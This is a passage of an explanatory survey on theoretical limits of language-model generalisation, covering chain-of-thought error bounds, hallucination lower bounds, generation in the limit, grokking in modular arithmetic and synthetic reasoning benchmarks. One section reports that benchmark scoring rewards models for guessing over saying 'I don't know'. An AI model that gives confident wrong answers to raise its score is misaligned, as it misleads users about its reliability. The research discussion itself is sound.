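The parity task from the previous section can meet this condition. Suppose the answer is the parity of the digits in a fixed but unknown subset of the 12 positions, which leaves 4,096 possible rules. If the training data contain only the 12 strings with a single 1, each example shows whether one position belongs to the subset. Together they determine the answer for all 4,096 strings, including the 4,084 not used in training.

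The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption about parity. Another rule might answer "odd" only when the subset contains exactly one 1. It agrees with parity on all 12 training strings but disagrees on a string with three ones in the subset. If H includes rules of this kind, the guarantee no longer holds, because the training data cannot determine which kind is right and that knowledge has to come from another source. Whether a trained network learns parity or the alternative is an empirical question, which researchers study in small models trained from scratch.

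### Tasks composed of known steps

Language models often use a form of shared structure called chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, study a task of T steps for which the training data contains neither complete solutions nor pairs of questions and final answers. It contains only examples of individual steps. The same model performs every step: it reads the current state, writes k tokens and adds them to the state. If R_i is its average loss on step i, then

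loss on the whole task ≤ (B k / ln 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

where B is a cap on the loss for one token.

The proof starts from the first mistake. Until then, every state is correct, so the model's input is of the kind on which R_i measures its loss. A model that always writes its most probable token makes a mistake only if it gave the correct token a probability of at most one half. Its loss is then at least ln 2 on that token and at least (ln 2)/k on average over the step. The final loss is at most B whatever happens afterwards. Every failure of the whole task therefore adds at least (ln 2)/k to the loss of some step.

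The result is more intuitive when stated in terms of errors instead of loss. If each of 100 steps fails with probability 0.001 when the state before it is correct, the whole chain fails with probability at most 0.1, whether or not the errors are independent. At 0.01 per step the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. Liang and colleagues also construct a task in which any mistake persists to the end. Its loss grows in proportion to the summed step losses, so no proof could remove that sum in general.

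Using one model for every step also reduces the uncertainty from the finite sample. With T steps and n examples per step, this uncertainty grows as √(T/n), instead of T/√n for separate analyses of each step. For nine steps and 1,000 examples each, that is 0.09 instead of 0.28, ignoring constants. However, the full bound for language models also depends on the number of trainable parameters, so for a model with billions of them it explains a pattern but doesn't give a usable number.

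The theorem is consistent with the impossibility result because the new task combines familiar kinds of steps. It requires the training examples for each step to come from the same distribution as the new task's correct intermediate states. When they don't, Liang and colleagues add a term for each step, equal to the largest difference any model in the class could have in average loss between the training states and the task's states. For a new kind of step, that term can be as large as the loss. Like λ, it depends on correct answers from the new domain.

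### How well the steps combine in practice

To test this, Liang and colleagues created Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five operations are reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling every letter, removing repeated neighbours, and moving the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 5,000 individual steps, arranged in chains of different lengths. They tested each version on 500 new problems of each length and averaged the results over three training runs.

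| Training chains | Steps written out | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 1 step | no | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 steps | no | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | no | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

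Writing out the steps made a very large difference, but the version trained on single steps, which is closest to the theorem's setting, solved only 22.3 per cent of the nine-step problems. It solved 91.8 per cent of the three-step problems, so a constant success rate per step would have given about 77 per cent on nine. The gap probably arises because each state includes the list of remaining operations. A model trained on single steps presumably had only lists of one operation in its training data, so the states in a nine-step problem fall outside its training distribution, which is when the theorem needs its extra term.

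In another experiment, Liang and colleagues removed one operation from all the longer training chains and kept it in the single-step examples. Accuracy on nine-step problems ranged from 66.7 per cent when the missing operation was doubling to 87.1 per cent when it was reversal. The model could therefore usually apply an operation in a longer chain after training on it only in single steps. When they left the remaining operations and current input out of the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4 to 67.6 per cent. This supports the theorem's requirement that each state contain all the information needed for the next step.

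They also fine-tuned two older models on 30,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.4 per cent before this training, 79.2 per cent after training on worked solutions and 19.4 per cent after training on final answers alone. When they selected training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer, the model still scored between 78.6 and 79.5 per cent.

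This is weak evidence about new domains. Liang and colleagues describe the change as a shift within one family of problems, not a transfer between unrelated sources. Deleting or falsifying one step in half of the training solutions lowered the score only to 75.7 per cent, which suggests that much of the model's skill came from earlier training. Atom-Task is the better test because the researchers controlled which combinations appeared in fine-tuning, although they did not control what Qwen3-4B had learned earlier.

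### How errors grow along a chain

Capping the loss at B obscures how bad a wrong answer can become. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses losses without a cap. It describes a chain of thought as a series of questions, each of which can depend on the earlier answers. For example, a model can compute 7 × 26 by working out 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. A model trained only on elementary sums like these can still solve a kind of multiplication that was not in its training data.

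The bound on the final error has two parts. The oracle-trajectory risk is the model's error on the last question when all the earlier answers are correct. This is a target error in the sense of domain adaptation, and it is small if the last question resembles the training questions. The trajectory-mismatch risk is the difference between the model's answer to the last question it actually reaches and its answer to the one it would have reached with correct earlier answers. Suppose the model's only mistake is 7 × 2 = 15, so it computes 150 + 42 = 192. It would have answered 140 + 42 correctly, so the oracle-trajectory risk is 0, but the mismatch is 10 because the original error of 1 was multiplied by 10.

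Zhang and colleagues prove that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large, even for a model whose answer to every question is close to the truth. It can be limited only if the loss, the model's answers and the way each question depends on earlier answers are all stable, meaning that small changes in the input cause only limited changes in the output. The error then stays bounded or grows linearly or exponentially with the number of steps.

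A simple calculation shows how these patterns arise. If each of ten steps multiplies the existing error by a constant and then adds 0.01, the final error is about 0.02 for a constant of 0.5, 0.1 for a constant of 1, and 10.2 for a constant of 2. Stability is a natural assumption for rounded measurements, but much less so for code and proofs, where one wrong symbol can invalidate everything after it. Liang and colleagues treat any wrong token as a possible total failure, which is more realistic for code and proofs.

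### Sets of answers and the option to refuse

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee for almost any model by returning a set of answers instead of one. A developer sets aside examples with known answers and scores each by how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to it. With 99 examples and a goal of including the right answer 90 per cent of the time, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off.

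The guarantee requires the 99 examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so the set contains the right answer with probability at least 90 per cent. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets may be too large to be useful. The 90 per cent is an average, so the set could always contain the right answer for easy inputs and never for the hardest tenth.

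A change of domain breaks exchangeability. If a developer computes the cut-off from Python requests and every correct NanoLang program scores above it, the sets for NanoLang never contain a correct program, though the guarantee for Python still holds. A developer who knows how much more common each input is in the new domain can weight the scores to compensate. But inputs that never occur in the old domain have no scores to weight, so the method fails in the same region A as before.

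In testable learning, the learner first tests its data and returns a rule only if the test passes. Any rule it returns must have a low error rate with high probability, and the test must rarely fail when the learner's assumption about the data is true. In the version for learning across domains, the learner receives labelled examples from the source domain and unlabelled inputs from the target domain, and it may reject the target sample as too different from the source.

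For division, the test can look for target requests on which the two rounding conventions disagree. If it finds one, such as −7 divided by 2, the learner refuses. If 100 random requests contain no such case, the conventions disagree on at most about 3 per cent of the target, with 95 per cent confidence, and the learner can return either one. This avoids the impossibility result because the learner can refuse when the sample shows that region A matters. The test still assumes that one of the two conventions is right in the target, and the learner cannot confirm this from unlabelled requests.

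A class of large networks is usually flexible enough to contain one that fits all the training examples and gives a different answer to almost any new input, so a test of this kind would reject nearly every new domain, including harmless ones. To make the test useful, a developer would have to restrict H to fewer rules, which again requires knowing something about the right rule in advance.

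## Theorems on why plausible text is sometimes false

Besides answering questions, a language model produces statements of its own, and some of these are false even when the domain stays the same and every training document is true. Theorists have proved lower bounds on how often this happens. The bounds depend on how many facts are missing from the training text and on an assumption about what a model can infer about them.

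### Missing facts and calibration

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) starts from a large set of plausible statements, such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A distribution p describes how often each statement occurs in real text. Statements with nonzero probability under p are facts, and the rest form the set of hallucinations, H. The training corpus consists of n documents drawn independently from p, each containing at most one fact and no hallucinations. The trained model generates statements without a prompt, with probabilities g.

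U is the set of statements missing from the corpus. The missing mass p(U) is the chance that the next real document contains a fact that is not in the corpus, and g(H) is the model's hallucination rate.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to statements. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 to each of 100 statements, or 0.1 in total. The model is calibrated on this group if the 100 statements together make up 10 per cent of real text, even if half of them never occur. The miscalibration Mis(g,p) measures how far the model departs from calibration across all such groups, and is zero for a calibrated model and at most 1.

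Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, restate one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds as

g(H) ≥ p(U) − Mis(g,p) − K(n + 1)/(δ|U|)

Here K is the largest number of facts the world can contain, |U| is the number of unseen statements, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It follows because a calibrated model gives unseen statements roughly as much probability as they have in real text. If the model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and far more of them are false, nearly all of that probability falls on false ones. The last term allows for true statements the model generates by chance and for imprecise calibration. With a missing mass of 0.2, miscalibration of 0.05, 10,000 facts, 1,000 documents, 20 billion unseen statements and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.01 and the model hallucinates at least 14 per cent of the time.

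The last term grows with the corpus size n. For birthdays, which have only about 365 candidate statements per fact, it exceeds 1 after a few hundred documents, and the bound is then trivially true. Kalai and Vempala remove n by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. This changes the term to 2K/(δ|U|), which is about 0.11 for birthdays at δ = 0.05.

### Estimating what the corpus lacks

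The Good–Turing method uses the corpus to estimate the missing mass, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose 1,000 documents each contain one fact, and 200 of those facts appear exactly once. The estimate is 200/1,000, or 20 per cent. If we set aside one document, the other 999 lack its fact for exactly 200 of the 1,000 possible choices, so the next document should contain a new fact about 20 per cent of the time. Kalai and Vempala's margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 15 percentage points with 1,000 documents and half a point with a million.

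The estimate implies different hallucination rates for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about lunch state something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of its lunch reports. Titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so missing mass does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. They also show that the lower bound cannot be much higher in general. A program that repeats known facts 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random would be nearly calibrated on the corpus above and would hallucinate at most 20 per cent of the time.

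Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They trained bigram models, which choose each entry based only on the one before it, and varied how often records were repeated in the training data. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, hallucination rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the hallucination rate to stay below the share of facts seen once. Some of these errors come from a poor model rather than missing facts, because a bigram model chooses the year from the genre alone and can attach the wrong year to a film even when the corpus contains the right one.

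They also fine-tuned four small, older models on invented biographies. Repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times late in training made T5-Small less calibrated and cut its hallucination by roughly 40 per cent. Late repetition had the opposite effect on two GPT-2 models, while early repetition reduced their hallucination by 8 to 10 per cent. The experiments support the predicted direction but do not give a rate applicable to a current large model.

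### From generating to classifying

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues derive the result from a classification task. A classifier sees valid statements half of the time, drawn from the training distribution, and errors the other half, drawn uniformly from the set E of possible errors. A language model can do this task by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. If V is the set of valid statements, then

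generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − c

where c is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted statements. It is another measure of miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining tends to make it small, because otherwise rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its penalty.

Twice the classification error equals the share of valid statements that the classifier rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so accepted errors make up at least as large a share of the model's output as they do of all errors. The total probability of the rejected statements under the model is within c of their total probability in real text. The valid statements among them account for at most |V|/|E| of probability, so the rest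 falls on errors. Adding the probabilities of the accepted and rejected errors gives the bound.

Suppose some people's birthdays never appear in the corpus, and real text always gives a date. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates rejects them all, so its classification error is one half. If "I don't know" also counts as valid, |V|/|E| is 2/364. The bound then implies that the model is wrong at least 99 per cent of the time, close to the true figure of 364 in 365.

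The paper also extends the Good–Turing argument to prompts. The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If this rate is 20 per cent for birthdays, a calibrated model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The theorem's correction terms lower the guaranteed minimum error rate to about 8 per cent for a million training examples and 18 per cent for 100 million.

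The classification bound also covers errors not caused by missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's errors to its being a poor model for this task, since anyone who can spell the word can work out the answer.

### Abstention and grading

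These bounds apply to calibrated models, and later training can reduce calibration. A system that used a database of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining.

They attribute the persistence of hallucination partly to tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed give no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) repeats the argument. On such a test, a model scores higher if it declines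 fewer questions and answers more of them correctly, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, even if it also gives more wrong answers.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain and score 0, while one that is 95 per cent sure would expect 0.5 and should answer. This scoring rewards a model for judging its own reliability but doesn't give it the facts it lacks.

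### Innovation without calibration

Das and Srivastava prove, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, that giving up calibration does not let a model avoid hallucination if it still generates new statements. They define the innovation rate, g(U), as the probability that the model gives to statements outside its training data.

Every hallucination is an innovation, because the training data contains only facts. The converse needs two assumptions: there are at most K facts, and, given the corpus, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement is then true with probability at most K/|U|, where U is the set of unseen statements. If the model can generate some unseen statement, then with probability at least 1 − K/|U| that statement is false and the model has a positive hallucination rate. The proof does not use calibration or the size of the corpus.

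For ordinary language models this adds little by itself, because their probability formula gives every string some chance of appearing. The bound on the rate is more informative. With probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

Suppose 30 per cent of a model's statements are new and at most one unseen statement in a million is true. Then, with 99 per cent confidence, at least 29.997 per cent of the model's statements are false, which is almost all of the new ones.

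Das and Srivastava also prove a weaker bound that holds with the higher probability 1 − K/|U|. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of it falls on false ones. If the model concentrates it on a few, the most likely one is almost certainly false. In both cases, g(H) is at least g(U)/(K + 1). With K = 1,000 facts and an innovation rate g(U) of 30 per cent, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is only 0.03 per cent.

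They show that calibration together with any missing mass implies innovation, so their result covers calibrated models too. But converting missing mass to innovation also loses a factor of K + 1. With K = 1,000 facts and a missing mass of 20 per cent, the result guarantees an innovation rate of only 0.02 per cent. However, this guarantee does not disappear as the corpus grows.

A model can still avoid false statements by abstaining. In Kalai and Vempala's version, a document without a fact counts as already seen, so a model that outputs "I don't know" is not innovating. Looking things up helps similarly by enlarging the set of statements the system has seen, although the system can still produce statements outside that set.

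In their main experiment, Das and Srivastava used 2,350 customer reviews to train simple models that predict each word from the few before it. The innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate as judged by people and by four language models. However, the judges assessed whether each text was, or could be, a review, not whether its claims were true, so the experiment is better evidence that new text was plausible or implausible than that it was true or false. The researchers also repeated a test with invented biographical records, in which every new record was a hallucination. They note that this was to be expected, because nothing in the data connected one part of a record to another.

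### When unseen statements are not equally likely

Kalai and Vempala, like Das and Srivastava, assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the data. This is reasonable for the birthdays of people who never appear in the corpus, since knowing other people's birthdays hardly helps to predict theirs. It is slightly wrong for people who do appear, because one known date rules out the other 364. Both papers therefore allow a weaker assumption, under which an unseen statement can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. If half of the people are missing from the corpus, r is about 2 and the conclusions barely change.

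Arithmetic violates the equal-likelihood assumption. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and 1,799 possible totals, so one in 1,799 statements of the form a + b = c is true. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 of the true ones. A calculator that picks two numbers at random and prints their sum produces a statement outside the corpus 98.8 per cent of the time. If the assumption held, Das and Srivastava's bound would make at least 97.7 per cent of the calculator's output false, at 95 per cent confidence, but all of it is true. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule of addition makes each unseen statement either certainly true or certainly false, so the assumption fails. The weaker version of the assumption would need an r of about 1,800, and the bound would then guarantee nothing.

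The same is true of theorems that follow from known axioms, because the axioms give a reason to prefer these theorems to statements that contradict the axioms, even if the corpus contains neither. Kalai and Vempala explicitly exclude such cases and say there is "no statistical reason" for models to hallucinate on systematic facts. Their framework defines a fact as something that can occur in the source text, so a correct theorem that could never occur there would count as a hallucination.

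These results therefore don't settle whether a language model can derive new truths. A model may fail to do so because it hasn't learned the rule, as with letter counting, or because the derivation takes too much computation. Kalai and colleagues give decryption as an example of the second problem, since an encrypted message can determine its plaintext even when there is no practical way to find it.

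In a new programming language, the version numbers and many of the function names are arbitrary, like birthdays, but the language's rules determine what a program prints. The impossibility proof in the previous section applies to a program's output only while those rules are unknown.

### Valid new strings from examples alone

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a setting in which an opponent secretly chooses a language from a known list L₁, L₂, L₃, …, and reveals its strings one by one. A language here is any infinite set of strings, and the list may also be infinite. After each string, the generator must produce a string from the language that it has not yet seen, and it is never told whether it was right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some generator eventually stops making mistakes, whichever language the opponent chose and in whatever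 order the strings appear.

This is surprising because classical results by Gold and Angluin rule out identifying the language from such examples for most families of languages, as *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Raman, Li and Tewari, 2024) explains. A generator doesn't need to identify the language, because it can use one small enough to lie inside the true one.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm searches a list of languages for those that contain every string revealed so far. One of these is critical if it is a subset of all the others that come before it in the list, and the algorithm generates from the last critical language it has found. Suppose the list is the multiples of 3, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, in that order, and the opponent has chosen the even numbers. After 12 appears, all three languages remain possible, but only the multiples of 3 are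 critical, so the algorithm may wrongly produce 15. When 4 appears, the algorithm drops the multiples of 3. Both remaining languages are critical, so it generates from the later one, the multiples of 4, which are all even.

The same thing happens with an infinite list. Only finitely many languages come before the true one, and any that lacks a true string drops out when that string appears. Once these are gone, the true language becomes critical, and every critical language later in the list lies inside it.

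The algorithm produces a new string at every step and still stops hallucinating. It can do this because the list provides information about which unseen strings belong together, and because the algorithm does not need to match how often strings occur. The theorem does not cover birthdays, since there are uncountably many ways to assign dates to an infinite sequence of people and no list can contain them all.

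The theorem does not guarantee that any particular string is correct when the list is infinite, because the generator may have no way to detect when its mistakes have stopped. The algorithm also has to determine whether a string belongs to a given language. No program can always do this for statements provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic, although a program can check a statement together with a proposed proof.

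To avoid errors, the original algorithm sometimes leaves out all but a vanishing share of the valid strings. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports an improved method that, in the long run, covers at least half of the strings in any language on the list, with the share measured by taking the strings in a fixed order. No method can guarantee a larger share in every case. Accepting some errors does not always help. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a family of languages in which a generator can cover no more than a vanishing share, however much it hallucinates.

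### Whether errors compound

Another argument for unreliability is that the chance of an error grows with length. As the first section calculated, a hundred steps, each 99 per cent reliable, all succeed only 37 per cent of the time. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) traces versions of this argument to LeCun and colleagues (2023) and Dziri and colleagues (2023).

The calculation holds only if errors are independent. If a model instead gets every step wrong on 1 per cent of tasks and makes no mistakes on the rest, each step is still correct 99 per cent of the time, and so is the whole answer. At the other extreme, every answer could contain exactly one mistake, at a random step, and none would be entirely correct. An error rate of 1 per cent per step is therefore consistent with any success rate from 0 to 99 per cent.

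Long answers can be worse than the formula predicts when errors depend on one another. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, so the error rate grows by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 1.02, an error rate that starts at 1 per cent reaches about 7 per cent by step 100. The paper offers this model as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

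Measured accuracy does not follow the simple formula either. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) discusses an arithmetic result in which accuracy fell from 59 per cent on three-digit problems to 4 per cent on four-digit ones. If the number of steps grew with the square of the number of digits, as in long multiplication, and the error rate per step were constant, accuracy on four-digit problems would be about 39 per cent. The paper also cites question-answering tests in which accuracy stayed flat as the text grew longer, provided the relevant fact was in view.

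Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that few tokens carry a real risk of error. They cite studies in which only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depended on distant context. If only 100 tokens in a 1,000-token answer carried a 1 per cent risk, the chance of an answer with no errors would be 37 per cent, compared with 0.004 per cent if every token carried that risk. They also note that mistakes often differ between attempts, so taking the most common answer can remove many of them. It would not remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

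The formula also assumes that mistakes are never repaired. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states a similar assumption in its analysis of long outputs, that later tokens can never undo an earlier error. This is reasonable for text that nobody revises. But if a model finds and fixes nine out of ten mistakes without introducing new ones, the error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and a hundred independent steps all succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

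## Experiments on models whose training data is fully known

Outsiders can rarely be sure what a large language model's training text left out. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a small artificial task, generating every training example with a program, and training a model from scratch (starting from random parameters) on only those examples. They can then check whether a test question was in the training data. They can also leave out one kind of example and keep everything else the same. If accuracy then falls, the missing examples are the likely cause.

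### A network that learned to add

Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers from 0 to 112, which wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a random 30 per cent of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but still did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

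Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, had already reported this kind of delayed success with arithmetic modulo 97. When they trained a network on half of the division table, it fitted the training examples within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to get the held-out ones right. In both studies each number is a separate symbol, so the input contains no hint that 50 comes after 49, and the network has to learn from the answers alone how the symbols are related.

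Copying the answer from a similar example would not work here. No other pair with 100 first or 50 second sums to 37. The reversed pair, 50 + 100, has the same sum, but the reverse of a typical held-out pair has only about a 30 per cent chance of being in the training set.

Nanda and colleagues examined the trained parameters and found that the network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies. With k = 1, the 113 numbers are evenly spaced around a circle. The number 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. Adding these angles gives 477.9°, which is the same position as 117.9°, where 37 is.

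If α stands for w_k a and β for w_k b, the network's middle layers add the two angles using the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The last layer then scores each possible answer c by a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. Each cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, 38 would score 0.998 and be hard to tell from the right answer, 37. The main network in the study used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these give 37 a score of 5 and 38 about −2.

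When the researchers tested this explanation by removing the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved performance. Replacing the network's scores with a fitted sum of the five cosines also reduced the loss on held-out pairs. These interventions are strong evidence that the network uses the rotation algorithm rather than merely containing traces of it.

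The network computes the right position on the circles for each new pair, which nearest-neighbour copying does not do. This could still be called interpolation, because the answers lie among the trained numbers. The algorithm can fill gaps in the table, but only for its 113 symbols. Each symbol's vector reached its place on the circles because training examples contained that number, so a number absent from every example would have no such place. The network also has no output for 113 or anything larger.

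The same method works for some other operations, such as multiplication modulo a prime. Every non-zero number is then a power of a single number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, that single number can be 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular multiplication learn this reduction to addition. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings led to different circuits even for addition.

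Power and colleagues' networks failed to generalise on some rules within the training budget. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised its examples, even with 95 per cent of the table for training. A memorised table and a general rule fit the training data equally well, but weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, seems to favour the rule. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, weight decay removed the memorised answers after the rotation algorithm had formed, and the late improvement did not occur without regularisation (training penalties of this kind). Regularisation isn't always necessary, since the million-step division run used none.

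### DataAlchemy: new tasks, lengths and formats

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to written reasoning. Its test environment, DataAlchemy, uses strings of letters and two main operations. F1 moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instructions F1 F2, a model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. The researchers trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch. They also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, whose answers to these puzzles had been random.

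In the table, an answer counts as correct only if both the intermediate steps and the final string are right. A dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

| Test | From scratch | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One or both operations new | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strings of 4 letters, as in training | 100% | — | — |
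| Strings of 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters | 0% | — | — |
| 2 operations, as in training | — | 100% | 100% |
| 1 operation | — | 0% | 0% |
| 3 operations | — | 0% | 0.26% |
| Input with 5% noise | — | 32.3% | 9.96% |
| Input with 30% noise | — | 1.09% | 0.22% |

The errors follow the training examples closely. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first step, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU instead of HUSP. Another model, trained on four-letter strings, answered a five-letter question with four letters. A model trained on the letters A to M also failed on strings made only of N to Z.

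Models trained on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 got every final answer right but every intermediate step wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model could repeat the steps from training and still reach the right string. The researchers then added a third operation, reversing the string, for which order matters. Models trained on a shift followed by a reversal and tested on a reversal followed by a shift scored zero on both the steps and the answers.

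The format test inserts, deletes or replaces symbols in the question. Insertions reduced performance the most, and changes to the letters or operations had a larger effect than changes to other symbols. This test is the hardest to interpret because some of its changes also alter the length or the task. For example, deleting a letter from APPL or one of two operations gives a different problem.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a form of pattern matching that training data limit. They support this with a bound on the average loss on test questions:

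test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 1 if they have no inputs in common. The bound is meant to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. When Δ is 1, the bound is at least 2B, which is more than the largest possible loss, so it neither guarantees success nor implies failure. The last term also assumes that the model was chosen without using the n examples, which is not true of a trained network. The support for the conclusion therefore comes from the experiments.

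### What the missing examples left undecided

In one of these experiments, the training data contained F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2, and the test used F1 F1. Whenever F1 came first in training, F2 came second, so a model could ignore the second instruction after an F1 and still make no training errors. Similarly, when every training string has four letters, always writing four letters fits the data as well as copying the length of the input. These are small cases of the impossibility argument from learning theory, in which two rules fit the training examples but disagree on the test.

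The near-zero scores show that the models followed the narrower rule. A person would probably have chosen the broader one, so the result counts against the idea that written steps alone give a model general procedures. But the training sets had very little variety. In the more varied Atom-Task experiments of Liang, Yuan and Zhou, a model could usually apply an operation learned in single steps to longer chains.

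Zhao and colleagues repaired the failures by fine-tuning models on a small share of examples with the unseen operations. A share of 0.00015 was generally enough for the models to generalise quickly. If this is a share of the 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter strings, it amounts to about 69 examples, far too few to supply the answers to the others. When the new task combined familiar operations, the models probably already had the necessary skills and mainly had to learn when to use them.

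The researchers call fine-tuning a patch that slightly enlarges the region the training data cover, and their experiments with new strings of letters support this. Accuracy recovered quickly when the fine-tuning examples were close to the test strings, but stayed at its lowest level when they differed by three edits. A few examples can show the model which operation to apply without teaching it to handle unfamiliar strings in general. For a developer, the repair is easy only if someone notices the failure and can provide correct examples.

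### Planning routes on larger maps

A study of visual planning found that the format of the reasoning played a larger role. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts text and images, on 1,000 maps from FrozenLake, a game in which a player must cross a grid to reach a treasure without falling into a lake. The maps measured from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 squares. The model's earlier training data are unknown, so the study controls only the fine-tuning data.

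The same map can be an image, a written description, a grid of characters or a list of coordinates. The reasoning trace, the working that the model learns to write before its answer, can also take several forms. A description trace explains the choice of each move in words. A coordinate trace records the positions of the player, treasure and lakes after each move. The researchers also tried traces of A*, a standard search algorithm. These traces list the squares still to explore, those already explored, and the links needed to recover the route.

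They tested the models on new maps of the trained sizes and on maps from 7 × 7 to 10 × 10. In the last column of the table, the treasure is also at least six rows or columns from the player, which is farther than on any training map.

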